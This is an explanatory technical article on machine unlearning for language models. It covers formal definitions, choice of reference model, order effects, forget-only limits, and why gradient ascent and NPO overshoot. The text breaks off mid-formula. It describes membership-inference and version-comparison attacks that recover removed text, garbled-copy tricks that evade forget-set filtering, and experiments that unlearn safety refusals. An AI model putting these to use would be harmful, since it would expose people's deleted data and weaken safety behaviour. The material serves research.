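# Unlearning that makes a language model look as if it never learned the content

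## What it means to be indistinguishable from a model that never learned

A large language model continues text by computing a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts a large body of text well. The weights absorb facts and sometimes whole passages from that text, without any record of which document contributed what. Deleting a document from the training files doesn't change models that have already learned from it. Machine unlearning attempts to change the model itself so that it no longer has the knowledge. In its strictest form, the goal is a model that nobody can distinguish from one that was never trained on the document.

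Suppose a developer trained a model on data that included a twenty-page biography of Delfina Marroz, a fictional novelist born in Lisbon, and the model must now unlearn it. No other document mentions Marroz, so everything the model knows about her came from those pages. The biography is the *forget set*. The rest of the training data is the *retain set*, though in practice many methods use only a sample of it. The model as first trained is the *original model*. *Post-hoc unlearning* changes this model after training, and the result is the *unlearned model*. The unlearned model is compared with the *reference model*, which the developer would get by training without the biography. Papers also call the reference model the retrained, oracle or gold model.

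The reference model is not blank on the subject of Marroz. Ask it where she was born and it will answer in good prose, guessing from a Portuguese-sounding name, and some of the time it will guess Lisbon. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, stress this point: if the retrained model gets a question right by generalising from other data, the unlearned model should get it right too. What has to go is only the extra knowledge that came from training on the forget set. (Removing particular examples and removing a whole concept are different jobs, but here they coincide, since the twenty pages are all there is.)

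The oldest reason for wanting this is to respect people's wishes about their personal data. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with an email from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million people, telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. European law gives people a similar right in certain circumstances, and a model that matches the reference model has stopped using the data in a fairly literal sense. The other reason is to keep the removal itself private. If a model behaves oddly whenever Marroz's name comes up, a stranger can infer that she was in the training data and that somebody wanted her out. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested 258 unlearned models and identified forget-set examples with up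 to 99% accuracy. They point out that such inferences can expose both sensitive training data and the model developer's internal policies.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Ginart and colleagues gave the first definition that works for training procedures with randomness in them. Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the training procedure, $D$ for the full training data, $D_f$ for the forget set and $\mathcal{U}$ for the unlearning method. Unlearning is *exact* when

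$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), D, D_f) \overset{d}{=} \mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_f),$$

where the sign in the middle means "equal in distribution": each possible model is exactly as likely to come out of unlearning as out of retraining. One exact method is always available, which is to throw the original model away and retrain. The difficulty is cost. For neural networks, according to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a research competition, the only known exact route is to retrain the model or parts of it.

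Exactness also concerns only the forget set. Ginart and colleagues note that a procedure that printed its whole dataset could satisfy it, as long as the printout omitted the deleted record.

Most work therefore settles for something close to equality. The usual measure comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can reveal about one person's record. In the form that Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, adopted, let $U$ be the model that unlearning returns and $R$ the model that retraining returns. The method achieves *(ε, δ)-unlearning* if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

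$$\Pr[U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[R \in S] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[R \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U \in S] + \delta.$$

$S$ can be read as the set of models on which some test comes out positive, such as all models that give "Lisbon" more than half the probability after "Delfina Marroz was born in". Under the first inequality, no test can come out positive much more often on unlearned models than on retrained ones. The second inequality sets the same limit with the roles swapped. It is needed because the first could still hold with a tiny ε if one retrained model in a hundred had a quirk that no unlearned model had, and anyone who found that quirk would know for certain that the developer had retrained. Setting both ε and δ to zero recovers exact unlearning.

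Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. An observer meets a single model and wonders whether the developer unlearned the biography or retrained without it. Before looking, she puts the chance of unlearning at 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1. She then runs any test she likes. Whatever the result, it was at most $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$ times as likely under one story as under the other, so her odds can rise to 1.105 to 1 at most, and 1.105 / 2.105 is about 52.5%. By the same reasoning they cannot push her below about 47.5%. For a general starting belief $p$, the ceiling is

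$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)e^{-\varepsilon}}.$$

Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, give this bound for whether a given person's record is in a database, and the same arithmetic applies here. They also bound the shift across all starting beliefs. For ε = 0.1, the largest possible shift is about 2.5 percentage points.

The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. In *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a privacy researcher who blogs as Ted calculates that at ε = 1.1 an observer who starts with a 50% suspicion can end up between about 25% and 75%, and that at ε = 5 a 10% suspicion can rise to 94%. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) measured lower bounds on ε for popular unlearning methods. The bounds often exceeded 50, far above both of those values, for methods without a proof,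 but stayed very low for methods with one.

The other number, δ, is an allowance for rare failures. If δ is one in a million, unlearning may return, with that probability, a model that retraining would never produce, and an observer who sees it can tell that it was not retrained. Kazan and colleagues warn that the ε guarantee can fail with probability greater than δ. They show more weakly that for ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, an observer who starts at 50% stays within 48–52% (rounded) with at least 99% probability.

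### Why the definition compares distributions

Retraining a model without the biography can produce many different models. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order, and a number called the seed controls both. Two developers who retrain on identical data but with different seeds get different weights and slightly different answers. If "indistinguishable" meant "identical to one particular reference model", a model that never saw the biography could fail the test just because it was trained with a different seed.

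A criterion is too loose if it accepts any model that retraining could have produced. Neel and colleagues attribute a standard of this kind to an earlier scheme that splits the data into parts and retrains only on the affected ones. But if unlearning always produces a model that retraining would produce once in a billion runs, that is strong evidence that the two procedures differ. The definition therefore compares how often each procedure produces each kind of model. Checking this properly takes many runs of both, which is very expensive for a large language model.

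Comparing the weights directly is harder still, because, as Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, observe, it means comparing distributions in a space of millions or billions of dimensions. Researchers mostly compare outputs instead, and a common tool is the *KL divergence*. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

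The divergence is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are equal, and swapping them generally changes its value. Suppose the reference model gives "Lisbon" a 20% chance as Marroz's birthplace and the original model gives it 90%. Counting only "Lisbon" and "anything else", and using natural logarithms, the divergence of the original from the reference is about 1.36. If an unlearning method lowers the original model's 90% to 0.1%, the divergence is still about 0.88, because the reference model, which never learned the answer, says "Lisbon" 20% of the time.

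Georgiev and colleagues use the same quantity to compare groups of models, which accounts for variation between random seeds. For each example, they collect an output from each of many unlearned models and many retrained ones, then compute the divergence between the two sets of outputs, where zero is perfect. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) define a less demanding standard, *retrain equivalence*, in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. It requires the squared distance between the predictions of one unlearned model and one retrained model, averaged over a set of test inputs, to stay below a chosen tolerance. Since two retrained models also disagree a little, a tolerance much tighter than that disagreement would make no sense.

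### Who is looking

Whether an unlearned model is indistinguishable from one that never learned the content depends on who is comparing them. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, allow the distance between the unlearned and retrained models to be measured over weights or behaviour, and regard several choices as reasonable as long as the baseline is always a retrained model. Each choice implies an assumption about what the observer can see. Four cases, ordered from weakest to strongest, cover most of the literature.

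| Observer | What they have | What they could try in the Marroz case |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Replies to prompts | Ask for her birthplace many times and count the answers |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each possible next token | Compute the probability of a sentence from the biography |
| Weights | The whole model, including its internal activity | Search the activations for the facts, or train further on related pages and time how fast they return |
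| Weights plus the original model | The model before and after | Compare what the two give for the same prompts |

An observer who sees only a model's text may still be able to distinguish it from a model that never learned the content. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) draws completions from two sources and tests whether they come from the same distribution. This is feasible with few samples because a handful of tokens usually hold most of the probability at each position. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could detect unlearning from replies or from token probabilities, with over 90% accuracy even on prompts unrelated to the removed content.

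An observer who sees the model's probabilities can still detect more than one who sees only its output text. The model might have a one in a billion chance of producing an exact sentence from the biography. Sampling would almost never produce that sentence, but an observer with the probabilities can tell one in a billion from one in a trillion. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) concludes that detectors of copyrighted text are strictly harder to defeat when they use probabilities than when they see only strings.

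The ranking has a useful logical consequence. A model's text comes from its probabilities, and its probabilities come from its weights. Sarmasarkar and colleagues rely on a standard fact about (ε, δ) guarantees: anything computed from the unlearned model inherits the guarantee. If the weights pass, then so does the text, and a million queries to the same model use up no more of the allowance than one. (A second, independent unlearned model would use up more; in the simplest case the two values of ε add.)

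Matching the reference model's text doesn't guarantee matching its weights. A developer could leave the original weights untouched and add a filter that substitutes the reference model's answers whenever Marroz comes up. Someone reading only the text would notice nothing, but someone with the weights could still get the original model to recite the biography. Neel and colleagues' definitions allow a legitimate version of this gap. A developer may keep a secret internal state and publish only a noisy copy, but a method counts as "perfect" only if the internal state is also indistinguishable.

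The (ε, δ) definition limits what anyone can learn by comparing the unlearned model with retrained ones, but not what they can learn by comparing it with the original. Suppose the developer retrains from scratch, which is the best possible unlearning, and the probability of "Lisbon" drops from 90% to 20%. The developer could prevent that drop only by leaving the knowledge in. Somebody who kept the original model can see the drop, see nothing like it for other novelists, and work out what was removed.

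Someone who has both the original model and the unlearned one can find out more about the removed data than they could from the original alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed this in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* for classifiers, including ones retrained without the deleted record. For one decision tree that generalised well, an attack on the original model alone did about as well as guessing at whether a record had been in its training data. An attack that used both models scored 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in language models, even ones retrained without the removed text. Using both versions, they recovered more of that text than they could from the original alone, in some tests about twice as many exact passages. An attacker could plausibly have both versions,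 since people download open-weight models and keep the old ones.

An observer with both sets of weights can also tell whether the developer unlearned the content or trained a new model without it. An unlearned model descends from the original, whereas a reference model normally starts from new random weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of descent among 21 open-weight models. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, even though one model had gone through 750 billion tokens of further training. Typical post-hoc unlearning changes a model far less than that much training does.

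Neel and colleagues offer a partial defence. They add noise to the published model both before and after a deletion, so that even comparing the two versions reveals little about any single record. Their proofs cover convex models, which are simpler than neural networks because training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. The defence works because the original model never depended much on any one record, so it does not help with a biography that the original can already reproduce.

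## Which never-trained model is the right comparison

The Marroz biography has an obvious reference model only because nothing else in the training data mentions her. If the data had also contained an encyclopedia entry, some reviews of her novels and a pirated copy of the biography, a model retrained from scratch without the official file could still state that Marroz was born in Lisbon, and could perhaps recite passages of the biography.

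"A model that never learned about Marroz" could mean a model trained without that file, without any copy of its text, or without any mention of her. These models answer differently, so an unlearned model that matches one will not match the others.

### Examples and concepts

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" for two separate goals. They start by distinguishing training, which reduces a model's error on a finite dataset, from learning, which reduces its error on the wider population the dataset came from, including cases the model has never seen. They use *untraining* to mean reversing the effect of training on particular examples, and reserve *unlearning* for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent.

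Each goal has its own reference model. Untraining aims at $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_f)$, the target in the exact and (ε, δ) definitions, so in this vocabulary those definitions describe untraining. For unlearning, let $D_f^{\text{full}}$ be every example in $D$ that expresses the concept, of which the forget set $D_f$ may contain only a few. The result should be indistinguishable in distribution from

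$$\mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_f^{\text{full}}).$$

The two targets coincide if the forget set already contains every example of the concept.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly. The forget set consists of two circles and one star. Plenty of other circles remain in the data, but few other stars. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, because the remaining circles are enough to learn from, and it gets the star wrong. After perfect unlearning of "being a circle or a star", it gets every circle and every star wrong. (The illustration assumes that a model with no examples of a shape always fails on it, with no lucky guesses.)

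Whether a retrained model can still answer depends on how much the original model relied on the deleted examples. One measure of this is the *memorization score*. For a training example with input $x_i$ and answer $y_i$, it is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where the probabilities run over the random seeds of training. If models trained with the biography answer "Lisbon" 90% of the time and models trained without it do so 20% of the time, the score is 0.7. If the encyclopedia entry and the reviews lift the second figure to 85%, the score is only 0.05, and untraining the biography should hardly change the answer. Scores are highest for odd examples. A model will label a certain photograph of a cat "chair" only if somebody put that photograph in the training data with that label.

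*Cross-influence* is the same subtraction applied to a different example. It measures how much including example $i$ in training changes the chance of a correct answer on example $j$:

$$\text{xinf}(i, j) = \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] - \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j].$$

If a forget set has low memorization and low cross-influence, perfect untraining leaves the model as it is. If memorization is high and cross-influence is low, the model loses only the listed examples. If both are high, the model also gets worse at answering other questions, which is the intended result because the reference model answers them worse too.

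A model trained with differential privacy is the extreme case, since its training limits how much it can memorize from any one record. Untraining a single record from such a model requires no change, though the guarantee weakens for $k$ records, in the simplest case from ε to $k$ε. Unlearning a concept the model has learned well would still take a large change.

The choice of target also determines which tests are appropriate. A membership inference attack tests whether a given example was in the training data. Its failure on the forget set is evidence of successful untraining, but the model may still retain full knowledge of the concept from other examples. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite experiments on removing corrupted training data. Methods built for forget sets that held all the corrupted examples failed catastrophically when the forget set held only some of them.

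Removing a concept is closer to what people usually want with hazardous knowledge, but its reference model is harder to define. Often nobody can list every example of the concept, and a partial list doesn't determine what the concept is. Twenty pages about Marroz could be examples of Marroz herself, Portuguese novelists or literary biography. Researchers working on someone else's language model may not know whether its training data included their forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, because they arise from so many examples that no subset is the natural one to leave out.

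Yoon and colleagues would instead reserve "machine unlearning" for retraining that leaves out a precisely specified forget set, and call the rest suppression, editing, refusal or alignment. This dispute over names reflects a disagreement about whether concept removal has a reference model at all. For example, if a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, should it also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? Yoon and colleagues regard that as a policy decision that the training data cannot settle. Triantafillou and colleagues would reply that once someone has listed the documents that express the fact, retraining without them gives a definite answer. That seems right, but drawing up the list involves much the same policy decision.

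### Text that survives retraining

Even removing a particular text is ambiguous, because someone has to decide what counts as a copy of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and noted where it reproduced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 sequences. They then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word.

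When Liu and colleagues used a stricter filter, removing every passage that shared a run of five tokens with any of the sequences, the figure fell to about 1%. But this filter discarded about 31% of the training data, compared with about 0.05% for the exact-match filter.

Many of the surviving sequences were boilerplate, such as the standard paragraph that a genealogy website prints under every surname. Liu and colleagues searched the data for near-copies of a few randomly chosen survivors and found some for each one. The sequences that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model producing a distinctive passage that it had not seen in some form. The 40% therefore means that which model counts as "the model retrained without this text" depends on how much overlap the developer tolerates, not that language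 models can reinvent a deleted book.

Someone could deliberately exploit this ambiguity. Liu and colleagues took recent texts that the models could not have seen and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each by replacing tokens at random. No garbled version shared a long run of tokens with the original. After brief training on versions in which about half the tokens were random, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original word for word. A developer who compiled a forget set by searching for matching passages would have missed all of the garbled versions.

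A model that answers correctly after retraining can look like a failure to someone who wanted the information gone. Yoon and colleagues accept this result when the answer also appears in documents the developer is allowed to use. A developer who wants the model to say nothing about the subject needs a different standard. Liu and colleagues conclude that unlearning alone may not stop a model from producing a particular text.

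The reference model can also be less capable than the developer would like. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains its model on mathematical reasoning copied without permission from a competitor's model and must later unlearn it. The copied solutions have made the model better at mathematics in general. A model retrained without them would be worse even at problems outside the copied data, so the unlearned model must be too. A method that blocks the copied solutions but preserves the skill hasn't removed the data's influence, though it may be commercially attractive.

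Retraining the largest models may cost too much even when it is done only as a test. Yoon and colleagues suggest stating which substitute is used instead. If the forget set arrived during fine-tuning (the shorter, more specialised training that follows the main run), the developer can repeat just that stage without it. Otherwise, the developer can retrain a smaller model or use a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the forget set came in. Each substitute introduces its own differences. An early checkpoint, for example, also lacks everything the model learned afterwards, so an unlearned model that matched it would have forgotten far too much.

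### The order of training

Even if everyone agrees on the forget set and on what counts as a copy, choosing the comparison model is still difficult because developers train language models in stages, and the order of the stages affects the weights. The stages are typically a long run on general text followed by several rounds of fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues asked whether one unlearning method can bring models with different training histories to the same reference model.

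*Local* unlearning methods compute their updates from the forget set (the data to be unlearned) alone. The simplest is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, as ordinary training does, but to increase the model's error on the forget set rather than reduce it. Local methods are popular because the computation they need doesn't depend on how much other data there is.

Their theorem concerns linear regression, where a model predicts a number by multiplying its inputs by weights and adding up the results. There are more weights than data points, so many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well. Each stage of training chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise

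$$\|X\theta - y\|^2 + \mu\|\theta - \theta_{\text{prev}}\|^2.$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs of that stage's dataset and $y$ holds the correct outputs, so the first term is the model's error. The second is a ridge penalty, which keeps the weights close to $\theta_{\text{prev}}$, the weights from the previous stage. One model trains on dataset $A$ and then on $B$, and the other trains in the reverse order. Both then unlearn the same $k$ examples, with inputs $X_U$ and outputs $y_U$, by gradient ascent with step size $\eta$. The proof tracks the difference $\Delta_t$ between the two models' weights after $t$ steps.

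1. The two models start out different. If the data come from continuous distributions, there is zero probability that $\Delta_0$ vanishes, or that it has no component in the directions that the forget set's inputs span.
2. Write out one step of gradient ascent for each model and subtract. The outputs $y_U$ are the same for both and cancel, which leaves $\Delta_t = (I + M)\,\Delta_{t-1}$ with $M = \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top X_U$.
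3. The matrix $M$ acts only on directions that the forget set spans. In those directions each step multiplies the difference by a number greater than 1. In all other directions the difference stays as it was.
4. After $t$ steps, the growing part is therefore at least $(1+\rho)^t$ times its original size, where $\rho > 0$ is a weighted average of the growth rates.
5. A random test set of at least $k$ inputs picks up this growth in the models' predictions. The part of the difference that stays constant can hide it at first, but only by a fixed amount, so after some number of steps $t_0$ the growing part dominates.

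The average squared distance between the two models' predictions is then at least a positive constant times $(1+\rho)^{2t}$. If both models achieved retrain equivalence, this distance would be at most four times the tolerance that retrain equivalence allows. The lower bound grows exponentially with $t$, so it eventually exceeds that limit, and from then on at least one of the models must fail to achieve retrain equivalence.

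Suppose each step multiplies the difference by 1.1 and two predictions start 0.02 apart. They will be about 0.05 apart after ten steps and 2.3 apart after fifty.

The argument as stated requires both models to have the same reference model. They do if the forget set is all of $B$, because retraining then means training on $A$ alone, regardless of the original order. If the forget set is only part of $B$, each order has its own retrained model. The conclusion still holds, because the two retrained models stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep separating, but it may take more steps.

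A more serious limitation is that gradient ascent on a squared error does not converge. If it runs long enough, it drives each model arbitrarily far from any reference, with or without a twin. Practitioners therefore stop early, and in the first few steps the bound may be too weak to matter. Yu and colleagues therefore ran experiments to test whether order matters over the short runs used in practice.

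Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the same four datasets. Three of these taught the models to follow instructions, to answer questions about fictitious authors and to solve school mathematics problems, always in that order. The fourth, the forget set, contained 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests, and its position varied from first to last. Refusals are an unusual thing to unlearn, but they are a clear behaviour to measure. Without the forget set, the training sequence is the same in all four cases, so the four versions of each model share one retraining procedure. Yu and colleagues then unlearned the refusals using gradient ascent, a gentler variant called negative preference optimization (NPO), and a simplified version of NPO called SimNPO.

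The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each entry is the drop in the average log probability of a refusal across the standard wording and 20 paraphrases, so a larger number means more forgetting.

| Position of the refusals in training | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
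| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, models forgot most slowly when they had learned the refusals last. For the largest Qwen model, gradient ascent and NPO even left refusals slightly more probable than before. Yu and colleagues call the slower forgetting a recency effect, and suspect that a model fits the forget set especially closely when it has just finished training on it. The effect persisted in most of their checks with other learning rates, and when they changed how the learning rate falls during training.

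The side effects also depended on order. Yu and colleagues tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, before and after unlearning. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the drop in accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending only on when the model had learned the refusals.

These figures are changes from each model's own starting point. They don't alone prove that the models ended up far from the reference, because models that start in different places need different changes to reach the same endpoint. But a model that has just learned to refuse presumably has the furthest to go, and it moved the least. In two of the Llama models, versions that began with almost identical predictions on the test prompts diverged within a few steps. The experiments show that the outcome depends on a model's history, but Yu and colleagues did not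 measure how far any unlearned model was from an actual retrained one.

Whether gradient ascent removes a particular phrasing or the behaviour behind it can depend on the order in which the model learned its training examples, as well as on the method. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model three responses to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two differently worded ways of complying. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the compliant wordings. In four of the six possible training orders, only the target wording became improbable. In the remaining two, where the model had learned the target wording first, the other compliant wording became improbable too.

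Yu and colleagues conclude that, for a model trained in stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: path independence (it works without knowing the order of training), locality, and retrain equivalence. They call this an impossibility triangle. Their proof covers gradient ascent on linear models, and the extension to language models rests on their experiments.

One option is to give up locality and use retain data, though Yu and colleagues warn that the amount needed can grow with the complexity of what the model must keep. Another is to stop aiming for retrain equivalence. A developer applying unlearning to its own model also knows the order of training and could in principle take it into account. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for deletion during training (such as splitting the data into parts), and certified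 procedures, which come with a proof but need stronger assumptions about the model or more access to its data.

### What the forget set cannot reveal

The theorem about gradient ascent does not rule out a cleverer method that succeeds with the forget set alone. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves limits on every method that receives only the trained model and the forget set. The proof starts with two identical models that should end up different, the reverse of Yu and colleagues' setup, in which two different models should end up the same.

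Suppose a learner takes numbers labelled positive or negative and returns the smallest one labelled positive. In one dataset the two smallest numbers labelled positive are 3 and 5, and in another they are 3 and 9. Both trained models consist of the single number 3. Retraining without the 3 gives 5 on the first dataset and 9 on the second. The unlearning method receives the same model and the same forget set in both cases, and these inputs don't determine which answer is right.

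Adding noise to the answer blurs the difference, but only so far. Suppose the developer adds the same kind of noise to retrained models, and let $u$ be the chance that this noise carries a retrained model out of the neighbourhood of its correct value. The neighbourhoods of 5 and 9 don't overlap, so the unlearning method must miss at least one of them at least half the time. The corresponding retrained model misses it with probability at most $u$. Under an ε guarantee with δ = 0, the first probability can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the second, so

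$$e^{\varepsilon} \geq \frac{1}{2u}.$$

If the noise spoils one retrained model in a thousand, ε must be at least 6.2, which is very weak protection. Without noise, no finite ε is large enough. Radić and colleagues prove the general version for the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes this guarantee as a limiting case. They also have to require that the method leaves a model roughly unchanged when there is nothing to delete, because otherwise a method could pass by returning the same random model every time.

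Such collisions are common among standard learning methods. A support vector machine separates two classes of points with the widest possible margin, and the boundary depends only on the points nearest to it. After one of those is deleted, the new boundary can depend on other points that the trained model contains no information about. Radić and colleagues show that, for the usual form of this classifier, no useful forget-only method can guarantee any fixed ε for all datasets, even when deleting only one point.

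They also show that collisions exist for any learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors on its training data, as long as a limited number of labelled examples can single out each possible rule. The construction puts enough examples of one rule in the forget set that the learner picks that rule whatever the rest of the data look like. Once the forget set is deleted, the learner's choice depends on the remaining data.

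A forget-only method can still work if the trained model stores extra information. For example, exact unlearning would be easy if the model stored its entire training dataset. Radić and colleagues therefore ask how much a model must memorize to support later deletions. For the learner that returns the smallest positive number, a model that supports deleting up to $m$ examples must contain roughly $m$ times as much information about the data as the ordinary model.

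Ridge regression gives a starker case. Suppose the examples fall into categories, each example has a label of +1 or −1, and the model fits one weight per category. A category gets a weight of zero whether it has one label of each kind or three of each. With a penalty strength of 1, deleting a single +1 and retraining changes the weight to −1/2 in the first case and −1/6 in the second. Radić and colleagues construct such datasets in which every weight is zero, so the fitted model contains no information about which of the possible datasets produced it. Exact forget-only unlearning would need at least about a fifth of a bit of stored information per training example.

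These are worst-case results about simple learners. They don't rule out a forget-only method working for a particular request on a particular model, and Radić and colleagues did not calculate the bounds for modern neural networks. A language model has billions of weights and memorizes a good deal of its training data, so it may well contain some of the information that retraining would need. Nobody yet knows whether an unlearning method could extract that information in a form that supports a guarantee.

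## Why standard unlearning overshoots ignorance

The most common unlearning methods fine-tune the original model to minimise a *loss*, a number computed from the model's outputs or internal activity, without trying to work out what retraining would have produced. Training moves the model towards whatever behaviour makes the loss smallest. If that differs from the reference model's behaviour, more training eventually carries the model past the reference.

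Marroz's birth year is harder to guess than her birthplace. The biography gives it as 1931, and the original model, when asked, gives "1931" a probability of 0.9 (we treat the year as a single token). A model that never read the biography might spread its guess over about fifty plausible years, so we assume a reference value of 0.02.

### Gradient ascent

For prompts $x$ and answers $y$ in the forget set, gradient ascent minimises

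$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer. The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so this loss has no minimum. As *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out, the method can always make further progress by driving the probability closer to zero.

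The method also pushes harder as it goes. Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a score called a logit, $z_v$, for every possible token $v$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Write $p$ for the probability of the target token $y$. Then $\log p = z_y - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$, and differentiating gives

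$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_v} = -p_v \quad (v \neq y).$$

Each step therefore pushes the target's logit down in proportion to $1 - p$ and pushes every other logit up in proportion to that token's probability. When "1931" has a probability of 0.9, the downward push is 0.1. At the reference value of 0.02, the push should be zero but is 0.98, and at 0.001 it is 0.999.

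Suppose the model chooses only between "1931" and "anything else", and each step lowers the log-odds of "1931", $\log(p/(1-p))$, by $1-p$. It takes eleven steps to go from 90% to 50%, five more to reach about 2%, and only three more to reach about 0.1%. From there each step divides the probability by about 2.7, and after thirty steps in total it is roughly one in 50 million. Real models share weights between tokens, so their probabilities fall less regularly, but the training still pushes them down and has no point at which it stops.

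Standard unlearning can reveal the answer it was meant to remove. If a model assigns a few percent each to 1929, 1930, 1932 and 1933 but almost nothing to 1931, an observer who can read the probabilities can guess that 1931 was the answer.

Early researchers on language model unlearning did not regard overshooting as a fault. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) wanted the model's answers to differ from the forget set "as much as possible", and explicitly did not aim to match a retrained model. They applied gradient ascent to a model with 1.3 billion parameters to stop it giving harmful replies. After about 200 batches, the ordinary training loss on the forget set had risen to around 60. If that figure is an average per token, as is usual, it is far above the loss of a model that knows nothing, since guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens would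 give a loss of about 11. The model still gave harmful replies, presumably because the loss covers only the answers in the forget set and many other harmful answers are possible. After about 1,000 batches, it replied to the same prompts with only whitespace.

### Negative preference optimization

NPO, introduced in 2024, slows gradient ascent down. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

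where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. Differentiating this loss gives the gradient ascent update for each example, multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}.$$

At the start $r = 1$, so the weight is 1. As the answer becomes less probable, $r$ and the weight both fall towards zero. The table shows the resulting push on the logit of "1931".

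| Probability of "1931" | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (original model) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 0.02 (reference value) | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.67 |

With β = 1, the push has nearly vanished by the time the model reaches the reference value, but only by coincidence. The ratio $r$ measures how far the probability has fallen from its starting point, and nothing in the formula depends on where it should end. If the reference value were 0.5, NPO's push would still be 0.36 when the model got there. As with gradient ascent, the loss is smallest when the answer's probability is zero, though the model approaches that point much more slowly.

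NPO's loss also doesn't specify what the model should say instead, so it includes none of the fifty plausible birth years. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that NPO avoids the unbounded loss of gradient ascent but lacks any explicit positive signal.

### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) has a definite end point, but not one that resembles ignorance. It works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text. Write $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations at a chosen layer and $h_0(x)$ for those of the original model. RMU minimises

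$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\right\|^2.$$

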